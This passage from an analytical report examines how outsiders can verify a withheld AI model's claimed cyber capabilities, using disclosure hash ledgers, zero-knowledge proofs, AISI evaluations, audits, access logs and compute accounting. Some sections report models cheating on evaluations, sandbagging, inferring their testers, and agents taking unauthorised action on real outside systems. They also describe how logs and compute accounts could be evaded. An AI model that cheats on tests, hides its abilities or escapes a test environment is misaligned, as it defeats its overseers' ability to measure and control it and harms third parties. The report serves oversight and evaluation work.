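The reviewing firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they examined. Like the 198 reports in April, these were not a random sample, so the rate may not hold for the other 31,590. "Confirmed" also covers real flaws that someone else had already reported or that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

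In the ledger, "disclosed" means that Anthropic has told the maintainers, not the public. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, but a reply doesn't necessarily mean they agreed that the flaw was real. The 629 patches, about 12% of the reports, are the best evidence in the table because people outside Anthropic decided that their own code needed changing. Some of the other reports may be false alarms and others may be waiting for an overworked volunteer, but the total doesn't show how many of each there are.

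Claude's severity ratings are less reliable than the findings themselves. The firms agreed exactly with its rating for 88% of 1,868 findings, but for only 170 of the 302 it rated critical. Maintainers were more sceptical than the firms. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3% there. Anthropic says maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see. Even if that explains the gap, Claude's ratings are a poor guide to how many of the flaws are critical.

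### VulnCheck's audit

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has tracked Anthropic's findings since April. On 9 June, he reported in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without being opened and that 168 more would reach it within a month. The ledger also omitted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the only finding in the April announcement with a public identifier. Anthropic's disclosure policy set publication after 90 days or after a patch, whichever came first, in one place, but 45 days after a patch in another.

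Anthropic has since added the FreeBSD flaw but has not cleared the overdue findings. It acknowledged in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) that some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished. It gave the maintainers another 30 days and said it would publish the reports under a new policy that starts in January 2027. It did not say how many reports were overdue.

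Anthropic has a decent reason to hesitate, since publishing an unrepaired flaw exposes everyone who uses the software. But the deadline matters only when maintainers are slow to repair a flaw.

The new deadlines are shorter, at 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic says other models increasingly find the same flaws, so keeping one quiet protects users for less time. The wording is only slightly clearer. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps "whichever comes first" alongside a 30-day wait after a patch. The two are compatible if Anthropic first publishes a short notice and later the full details, but readers need to know which of those publications will reveal the document behind a hash. The company may also grant 14-day extensions, or change a deadline in "extenuating circumstances". The dates are therefore less useful for detecting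 a bluff, because Anthropic can miss one without breaking its promise.

Garrity's later criticisms are more mixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that the ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, 15 more than in September, and calls this "a staggering failure". But the dashboard's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. The ledger names a flaw only after its disclosure window closes, so many patched flaws probably aren't marked as fixed yet. Garrity's own list has 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low. Still, readers can check the 217 against the hashes, but they have to take Anthropic's word for many of the others.

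VulnCheck also reports that attackers are known to have used only 2 of those 442 flaws, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. As with GPT-2, a lack of misuse is weak evidence, because it could also mean that the precaution (here, reporting the flaws privately) worked.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had a worse experience. They received 34 reports from OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service that sends its findings without human review. According to VulnCheck, they decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and had yet to assess the other 9. Although curl is a single project, this is a reason to doubt that most unreviewed candidates are as good as the reviewed ones. It doesn't contradict the 94.2% rate, which applies only to reviewed findings.

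### Hashes that never open

Someone can appear to have predicted a football result by publishing separate hashes of a win, a loss and a draw before the match, then revealing only the correct prediction. A company could likewise publish hashes of 100 vulnerability reports and reveal only the best 20. Readers can detect this selective disclosure only if they know how many hashes there were and the company has to account for every one.

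Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, but if it withdraws an entry or marks it as a duplicate before revealing the finding, readers see only the hash, the date and the entry's status. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawn entries and about 1,670 duplicates, together 28% of the ledger.

Both can happen for innocent reasons. Editing a record changes its hash, so the old entry must be removed, and several runs of a model can find the same flaw. Anthropic also explained that removing duplicates and withdrawn findings had lowered three of its published totals in November. A company trying to impress people might not have disclosed that. But outsiders can't tell whether an unopened entry is a duplicate or an embarrassing mistake.

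The ledger's labels are hard to reconcile. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives 5,087 entries marked disclosed and 217 marked fixed. Adding VulnCheck's withdrawn and duplicate entries brings the total to 7,393, which is 44 more than the ledger contains. If the fixed entries are also among the disclosed ones, the total fits within the ledger and leaves about 170 findings that Anthropic has not yet reported to anyone.

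The ledger's total is also not fixed. It grew from 1,611 entries in May to 7,349 in November. The ledger covers less than a fifth of the candidates, so Anthropic still chooses which findings receive a hash. A fair test would require outsiders to save the list on a given day and Anthropic to open or explain every entry on it by a stated deadline.

An auditor could get much of the benefit sooner by picking unopened hashes at random and reading the documents in confidence. Because the hashes are already public, the company could not substitute better documents after seeing the auditor's selection. If one entry in ten were worthless, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor could sample the withdrawn entries in the same way.

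If Anthropic passed such an audit and opened every hash on time, readers would know that it could find real flaws in large numbers. But a company keeping its model for the benefit of its partners could also report the flaws and pass the audit. The reports are slight evidence against one form of the insider reading, that the company wants to exploit or sell the flaws, because such a company would be unlikely to ask others to repair them.

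### Results that anyone can check

A developer doesn't need a commitment when the model's output is harmless to publish, such as a mathematical proof. In a machine-checked proof, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. Readers don't have to trust the author or the model, but they do have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem the author claims to have proved.

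Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who presented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, wrote that he and Claude had also formalised the arguments "without assumptions" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is strong evidence of ability. Anthropic could have faked an easier result by quietly hiring a few good mathematicians, but the Riemann hypothesis had defeated mathematicians for too long for that to work.

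The proof doesn't show how the work was divided. Alpöge's own account is that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A finished proof also doesn't show how much it cost or how many other problems the model tried and failed to solve.

In July Anthropic published a result closer to the abilities it was worried about. Mythos Preview had helped to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents. Anthropic shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June and consulted academics to confirm it before releasing a full paper. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, noted that the model was still unreleased. Specialists could use the paper to check the attack without access to the model.

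HAWK was only a proposal, so the attack was much safer to publish than a way into a popular operating system. A developer can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous skill on a target like this, whose failure hurts nobody. But breaking one proposal doesn't show that the model could break the systems people rely on. Such results also win a company attention, so publishing them is as consistent with wanting publicity as with caution.

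### Zero-knowledge proofs

When the output is dangerous and there is no harmless substitute, a zero-knowledge proof can convince readers that a statement is true without showing them why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example. A program adds two secret numbers, and the person running it publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Readers learn that this person has two numbers that add up to 5, but not whether they are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

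Google used the method on a much larger problem in March 2026. Its researchers had designed more efficient ways for a future quantum computer to break the encryption that protects cryptocurrencies. Babbush and Neven (2026) explained in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google was withholding the designs to avoid helping attackers. The program took a secret design, simulated its central calculation on 9,024 random inputs, and counted the computing resources that calculation used. The proof was meant to show that Google had a design that gave the right answer every time and stayed within the published limits. A design that failed on one input in a thousand would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing.

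Seventeen days later Trail of Bits, a security company, published a forged proof that seemed to beat Google's on every measure. The company had no better design, but it had found mistakes in Google's simulator that made the program undercount, and Google's original checking software accepted the forgery. Google corrected the code, and the mistakes did not affect its scientific claims. A zero-knowledge proof guarantees that a program ran as written, not that it measures what it was meant to, so outsiders have to examine the code before they rely on the proof.

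By June other researchers had reproduced Google's designs and improved on them, according to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). The reproduction supported Google's claim more directly than the proof had, but it also ended the secrecy after about two months. Google's published figures may have shortened that time, since they showed how efficient a design could be.

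A developer could in principle use the same method to prove that a software flaw exists. The secret input would be the attack, and the public program would be a simulated computer running the software. The result would show that the attack made the software do something forbidden. The developer would have to name the software, which tells attackers where to look. The proof also has to cover every step of the computation, so large programs would require a great deal of computing power. A hash takes little computing power and gives attackers no such hint, but the hashed file could be empty.

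None of this establishes that a particular model did the work. In November Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that addresses this problem. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a provider first commits to a model and then proves that a given response came from it. An outsider could give a withheld model a harmless problem and confirm that this model, rather than a person or another program, produced the answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the proof takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as the answer. That might be acceptable for a short test, but hardly for a model that works on a problem for days.

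The Trail of Bits researcher who forged the proof could not say whether Google had been right to keep its designs secret, because judging that would have required seeing them. Google had offered its proof as evidence that it possessed the designs, but the proof could not show whether publishing them would have helped attackers, or whether that concern was Google's real reason for withholding them.

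## Testing whether the danger is real

Cryptographic proofs can show that a developer has something, but not how much harm it could do. To find that out, someone has to attempt a harmful task with the model in a safe setting. Developers run such tests themselves, but results from an outside evaluator convince more people.

### How an outside test works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Developers give it access to unreleased models, often with the filters that block hacking requests switched off so that AISI can measure what the models can do.

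AISI then gives the model hacking tasks. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to break into a small, deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. In a cyber range, it has to chain many such steps across a simulated network. AISI gives other models the same tasks because a score means little without a comparison.

The result also depends on how many tokens the evaluator allows. AISI capped Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens per attempt on a range, and the model was still improving when it reached that limit. An attacker who pays for more tokens might therefore do better than the published score.

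Before publishing, the evaluator has to check how the model got its answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test. Mythos Preview tried this in 7.8% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal cheating, so AISI's staff read the test records by hand. To the best of their knowledge, cheating has not inflated any published score. Any cheating they missed would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

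### AISI's tests of Mythos Preview

AISI published its first results about a week after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

A more realistic test was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second test, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence of how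 skilled it is with industrial equipment.

Both ranges are easier than many real targets because the model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The test therefore supports the claim that the model is dangerous to organisations with poor security, but does not establish Anthropic's larger warning about economies and national security.

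In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anthropic's partners were using this version, so the April report had understated what they had. But ten attempts is a small sample. The earlier version had finished The Last Ones three times, and two equally good versions would split nine successes at least as unevenly as six to three more than a third of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, makes a real improvement more likely.

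By then AISI was running out of hard tasks. Only six of its capture-the-flag tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Such results can show that a model has reached a certain level, but not how far beyond it the model could go.

The press drew opposite lessons from AISI's work. Computing ran the alarming headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. *UK gov's Mythos AI tests help separate cybersecurity threat from hype*, an article reposted by HEAL Security, said the model was not significantly different from other recent ones on tests of individual skills. Both had some basis, because AISI had found "continued improvement" on single tasks and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks. In May, The Decoder ran the headline *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear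 all cyberattack simulations*, though the set contained only two. An evaluator can make selective headlines harder to write by putting its main finding and its main caveat in the same opening sentence.

### Could small models do the same?

Releasing a dangerous model adds to the danger only if attackers can't already get the same help elsewhere. The best-known argument that they can came from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company whose AI system finds and repairs software flaws. In April, he described in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* giving small, cheap models the code behind two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

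All eight models recognised the first flaw, in which FreeBSD copied data from the network into a space that could be too small to hold it. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder because it depended on what happens when a number grows too large for the computer to store correctly. Only one model worked out the whole flaw, and another came close.

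But Fort had picked out the relevant piece of code for the models, and in some cases hinted at what to consider. He acknowledged that they would do no better, and perhaps worse, if they had to search a whole program on their own. A commenter in the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared his test to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack.

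The models also raised many false alarms. After a reader challenged the result, Fort gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions (small units of code), of which 10 are flawed. A model that caught all 10 but flagged two-thirds of the safe ones would raise 6,660 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 670 would be real. Repaired code probably looks more suspicious than ordinary code, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary code may be much lower. But even a 1% rate would produce about 100 false alarms alongside the 10 real ones.

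Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to Anthropic's. It gave several models, including Opus 4.6, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None identified either flaw.

Fort answers that a good system does the searching. Ordinary software can divide a program into pieces, send each piece to a cheap model and check the results. Fort later reported in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE's system had found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. AISLE also says it found six flaws in curl after Mythos Preview had found only one.

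These results are good evidence that a skilled company can find flaws in well-tested software without Mythos Preview. They are weaker evidence about what small open models can do. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE's system combines proprietary models with open ones that the company has trained on its own security expertise. Most criminals have no such system. And although AISLE found flaws that Anthropic missed, it might not have found the ones Anthropic caught.

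AISLE competes with the service that Anthropic was offering its partners, so it has an interest in the answer. But Fort was more careful than some of the coverage, such as The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles as small open models hunt the same bugs*. He wrote that Mythos Preview was almost certainly very capable, and that his experiments did not show open models finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack by themselves.

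### Finding a flaw and using it

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review attributes part of the disagreement to people confusing finding a flaw with exploiting it, which means building an attack that uses it. An attacker needs both skills, and Mythos Preview was further ahead in exploiting flaws.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched at about the same time, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that the early version of Mythos Preview was close to GPT-5.5, which partly supports sceptics who had argued that the two models were equal, but the version that went to partners was much stronger. Several of the scores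 in the index came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is not fully independent.

One of the widest gaps was on ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University helped build. In this test, a model tries to write a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview gained full control of that part of the browser in 21 cases. No other model did so under the same conditions, though one did twice with extra software of its own. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but outsiders had designed the tasks, a program scored the attacks, and Anthropic sent the complete records to the designers, who verified them. This way, a developer can get some of the credibility of an outside test without handing over its model.

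The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws reported was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's free credits paid for a very large search, which would have turned up more flaws with almost any good model. In curl, which people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

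XBOW, a security company that assigned ten experts to the question, was more impressed. It found that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, The Decoder reported in May. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

Fort was therefore largely right that other tools could already find flaws, and Anthropic was right that Mythos Preview was unusually good at exploiting them. On this evidence, releasing the model without safeguards would have helped attackers most with flaws they already knew about but could not exploit. These include flaws with public patches that many users have not yet installed. Epoch AI thought that wide availability would force everyone to install patches much faster.

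### How quickly other models caught up

Whether a release adds to the danger depends on when it happens, because other developers keep improving their models. Results on The Last Ones show how quickly that changed in this case.

| Model | Who can use it | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The public, with safeguards | Never finished; 16 steps on average |
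| Mythos Preview, early version | AISI and other testers | Finished 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| Mythos Preview, later version (April) | Anthropic's chosen partners | Finished 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | The public, with safeguards | Finished 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Anyone, by download | 11 steps on average |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Anyone, by download after its launch | Finished 1 of 10; 17 steps on average |

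By August, four publicly released models with private weights had finished the range, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. The evaluators had switched off the safeguards that ordinary users of the American models face, so the results don't show that anyone could have run such an attack by then. An anonymous criminal using those models would first have had to get round the safeguards.

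Models with downloadable weights are a better guide to what such a criminal can get, because users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best of them trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025. They were also cheaper to run. A full attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got much less far.

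Kimi K3, another Chinese model, finished The Last Ones once, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But it never gained full control on ExploitBench, while the strongest models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. Gaining full control, the skill that most distinguished Mythos Preview, was therefore also the slowest to spread. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to become widely available within 6 to 12 months.

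So withholding could delay attackers by months, and the value of that delay depends on what defenders did in the meantime. Most of Anthropic's reports had not led to a repair by November.

### What makes an evaluator believable

An evaluator's confirmation is informative only if the evaluator could have published the opposite. Outsiders can judge this by checking who pays the evaluator, who chooses the tests, who controls publication, and whether the evaluator has ever contradicted a developer.

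AISI does well on the first two counts. The British government set it up, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it tests. It had already run The Last Ones on other models, so it can't have designed the range to make Mythos Preview look capable. But its access depends on voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and it may have an incentive to find AI risks because its job is to study them. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's commentary, points out that AISI's task was to assess whether the model was a real advance, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

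AISI has also published findings that could embarrass developers. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. This only partly answers people who suspect that the danger is exaggerated, because they need to know that an evaluator would also say so if a model were less dangerous than its maker claimed. The Mythos reports come closest to showing this where AISI declines to draw conclusions about well-defended systems.

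Many other evaluators have less freedom. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found that most could use a model only as an ordinary customer would. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence what they tested, when they tested it, and what they published. Some companies did not name their evaluators. When an evaluator under such a contract publishes nothing critical, readers can't tell whether it found no problems or was not allowed to report the ones it found.

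Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched an institute called AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits. The paper he led cites financial auditing as a warning, since auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed in scandal. Auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients have a strong reason not to upset them. The paper proposes that AI auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard contracts so companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for ways of paying auditors that depend less on the companies they audit.

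Some of AVERI's supporters also have a stake in its work. Its funders include employees of leading AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI and could benefit if audits became normal, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The public can at least take these ties into account because the funding is known.

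Rules can also make evaluators less dependent on a developer's goodwill, because a developer that has to admit evaluators has less power to reward the friendly ones. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give outside evaluators free access.

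### Levels of assurance

People may hear "independently tested" and assume someone has checked everything. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so auditors can state how thorough their audit was.

| Level | Time | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safeguards on and off, and a few internal documents | What one system can do, if the company has been honest |
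| 2. Moderate | Months | Test records, use of computing power, some of the model's workings, and staff | Whether the company's own tests happened as described, and whether the tested model is the one in use |
| 3. High | Several years | The full workings of every model, and any other area of concern | Subtle errors and some deliberate deception |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | All the company's systems, computers and decision-making | Any serious attempt to deceive the auditor |

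The paper recommended the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 nobody could yet carry out the third or fourth, for technical and organisational reasons.

The first level is enough to check that a withheld model has the ability its developer describes, because the auditor can watch the model perform. It is much less useful for ruling out the insider reading, since a company could mislead the auditor by showing one model and using a stronger one in-house. The auditor would have only the company's word that no stronger model existed. Records of computing power would make such a model harder to hide, but auditors see those records only from the second level up.

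Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to lapse when those conditions change. AISI's April report on Mythos Preview would have needed such a statement from the start, because Anthropic's partners were already using a stronger version.

Audit labels can also mislead. Financial auditors have long complained of an "expectations gap", in which the public believes an audit rules out fraud, though the auditor promised much less. A company could advertise a first-level audit as proof of its honesty, and few customers would know that these audits are poor at detecting deliberate deception.

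### Capture, secrecy and models that recognise a test

Disclosure rules and standard contracts may not stop auditors from becoming too close to the companies they depend on for work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments supervise private auditors through a separate body that could withdraw their accreditation. They prefer this to audits by governments alone, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology. But there are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditor that lost one client would still lose a large part of its market. AISI is better placed in this respect because it can offend a company without losing income, though it would risk losing access.

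Confidentiality is harder to solve, because an evaluator that publishes all its evidence may also publish a method of attack. Under the AVERI proposal, the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while everyone else would get a summary or a redacted version. Those readers would have to trust the auditor's judgement about what to leave out, and the experiments on redacted documents suggest that the omissions would make the report less reassuring. A second evaluator could repeat the test in private and publish only whether it agreed. AISI and CAISI, both government bodies, already run some tests together, but working closely makes them less independent of each other.

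A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, for example by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In an experiment AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent inside a closed test environment worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of one of the people in charge, despite AISI's initial precautions. A model that can do this could in principle also work out when to hide an ability.

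Sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, does little to undermine a claim that the model is dangerous, since a model can't finish a 32-step attack by underperforming. It matters much more when a developer cites a low score as a reason to release a model. AISI has studied ten ways of detecting sandbagging, and auditors at the second level of assurance would look for it in the model's internal workings. Cheating inflates scores, and it significantly affected at least one outside test, an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the non-profit evaluator METR. Checking for both sandbagging and cheating takes time, and AISI warns that faster releases could pressure evaluators to skip some of the work.

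Testing can also be dangerous, because evaluators run the strongest models with the safeguards off. In August, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside the test during one of its cyber tests. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, said it would tighten its controls on internet access, and planned to have METR review the incident independently. Letting more evaluators test a withheld model makes the developer's claims easier to believe, but it also adds places where the model could get out of control.

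## Showing that a withheld model stays withheld

An evaluator can confirm what a model can do by testing it, but the test won't show who else is using it. A landlord can prove that he has the key to a flat by opening the door. To prove that nobody has copied the key, he would have to search everywhere a copy could be. A company that says it is withholding a model has this second problem, and it may be asking people to believe four different things:

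1. No unauthorised outsider has the model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model on other computers for good. Someone who only got into the hosted service would lose the model once the company noticed and shut them out.

2. Partners use the model only as agreed, for instance to look for flaws in their own software and not in a competitor's.

3. The company does not exploit the model privately.

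4. The company has no other powerful model that it hasn't mentioned.

Nobody can check whether a company is privately exploiting a withheld model until the company says what would count as exploitation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development, and that Anthropic reported an average fourfold gain in staff productivity. Anthropic was therefore openly benefiting from the model while withholding it. If a company made a narrower promise, such as not using the model to find flaws in rivals' products, an auditor could check whether the company had kept it.

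### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter.

One member of the group had some access through contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. Hart (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating* that the group combined this access with information from an earlier breach at another company to guess where Anthropic hosted the new model. The group reportedly stayed away from cybersecurity tasks, partly to avoid alerting Anthropic.

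Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access extended further. According to VKTR, Anthropic had still not confirmed in late April whether it had shut the group out.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the group copied the weights, so Anthropic could still end the access. But its claim that only chosen organisations could use the model had been false from the first day, and a reporter revealed this. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher, told Hart that Anthropic could log and track use of the model. Anthropic either wasn't watching closely enough or didn't recognise what it saw.

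David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also said China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the forum group had got in (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

Hart asked why a company that considered its model so dangerous had not monitored it better. The lapse is only weak evidence that Anthropic was insincere, because organisations can guard real dangers badly too. In 2007 the US Air Force flew six nuclear warheads across the country by mistake and took about a day and a half to notice. The lapse does show that when a company says a model is "restricted to vetted organisations", it can at best mean that it knows of no one else with access.

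### Access records

An auditor can look for unauthorised use of the model by comparing the developer's server logs, which record the account and time of each request, with the list of approved users. The auditor then signs a statement of its findings.

A dishonest developer could delete log entries before the auditor arrived, or run a second copy of the model on servers that keep no log. Publishing a hash of the log every day would expose later deletions, but not requests that the servers never recorded. The auditor could send its own requests at unannounced times and check that they appear in the log, but this would test only the routes to the model that the auditor knows about.

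Records are also of little use if nobody searches them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems on their own. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began to review the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests two days later. It found that Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files but searched them only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to.

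Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that by September Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four tests in which its models had reached the open internet. An auditor who read transcripts at random would almost certainly miss something so rare. If each test had left one transcript, a random sample of a million would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. An auditor therefore needs software that searches every transcript, and has to choose the search terms without the developer's help.

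Checking whether partners use a model as agreed is harder still. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether the partner owns the program or competes with its owner. The auditor would need to know which systems each partner is responsible for, and partners may not want an outsider reading about weaknesses in their software.

The monitoring that produces the records can have gaps too. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, AI agents run by outside researchers got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic said that it had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported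 it, and that the intrusion had not reached any model weights, according to a news summary, AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The assurance about the weights is only as reliable as Anthropic's monitoring, which may have missed the rest of the activity.

### Accounts of computing use

Access records can't reveal a model that the company has never mentioned. But training such a model takes a great many chips, which are hard to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes how an inspector could use this to look for undeclared work.

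In compute accounting, the developer declares every large job its chips have done. The inspector reruns parts of some jobs to check that they happened as described, adds up the computing that all the declared jobs required, and compares the total with what the data centre could have done. If the two match, no capacity is left over for a secret model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes this method for a developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above a certain size.

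Chips' computation is hard to account for because they spend much of their time waiting for data. According to Baker and colleagues, jobs use anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's capacity. Chips also repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a declared training run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. A developer could cheat by training without the repetition, claiming to have repeated the calculations, and using the spare third of the operations for a secret project.

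Baker and colleagues suggest attaching sensors to the chips to check whether their power use matches the declared jobs. These methods still have unsolved problems, and some error would remain. If a company had a million chips and its account were accurate to within 2%, it could hide the work of 20,000 chips. That is enough for a substantial training run and far more than a small team would need to use an existing model, so compute accounts are better at exposing secret training than secret use.

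A developer could also leave a whole data centre out of its declarations, or rent chips under another company's name. To rule this out, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards. A developer could also honestly declare a job as "research" without saying what the resulting model can do, so someone would still have to test it.

### Chips that sign for their software

Some chips can vouch for the software they run, through a process called remote attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, explains how it works:

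1. The chip starts the software in a sealed-off area of memory and computes a hash of its initial code and settings.

2. The auditor sends the chip a new random number, so that the chip can't reuse an old answer.

3. The chip signs the hash and the number with a secret key.

4. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of the approved software.

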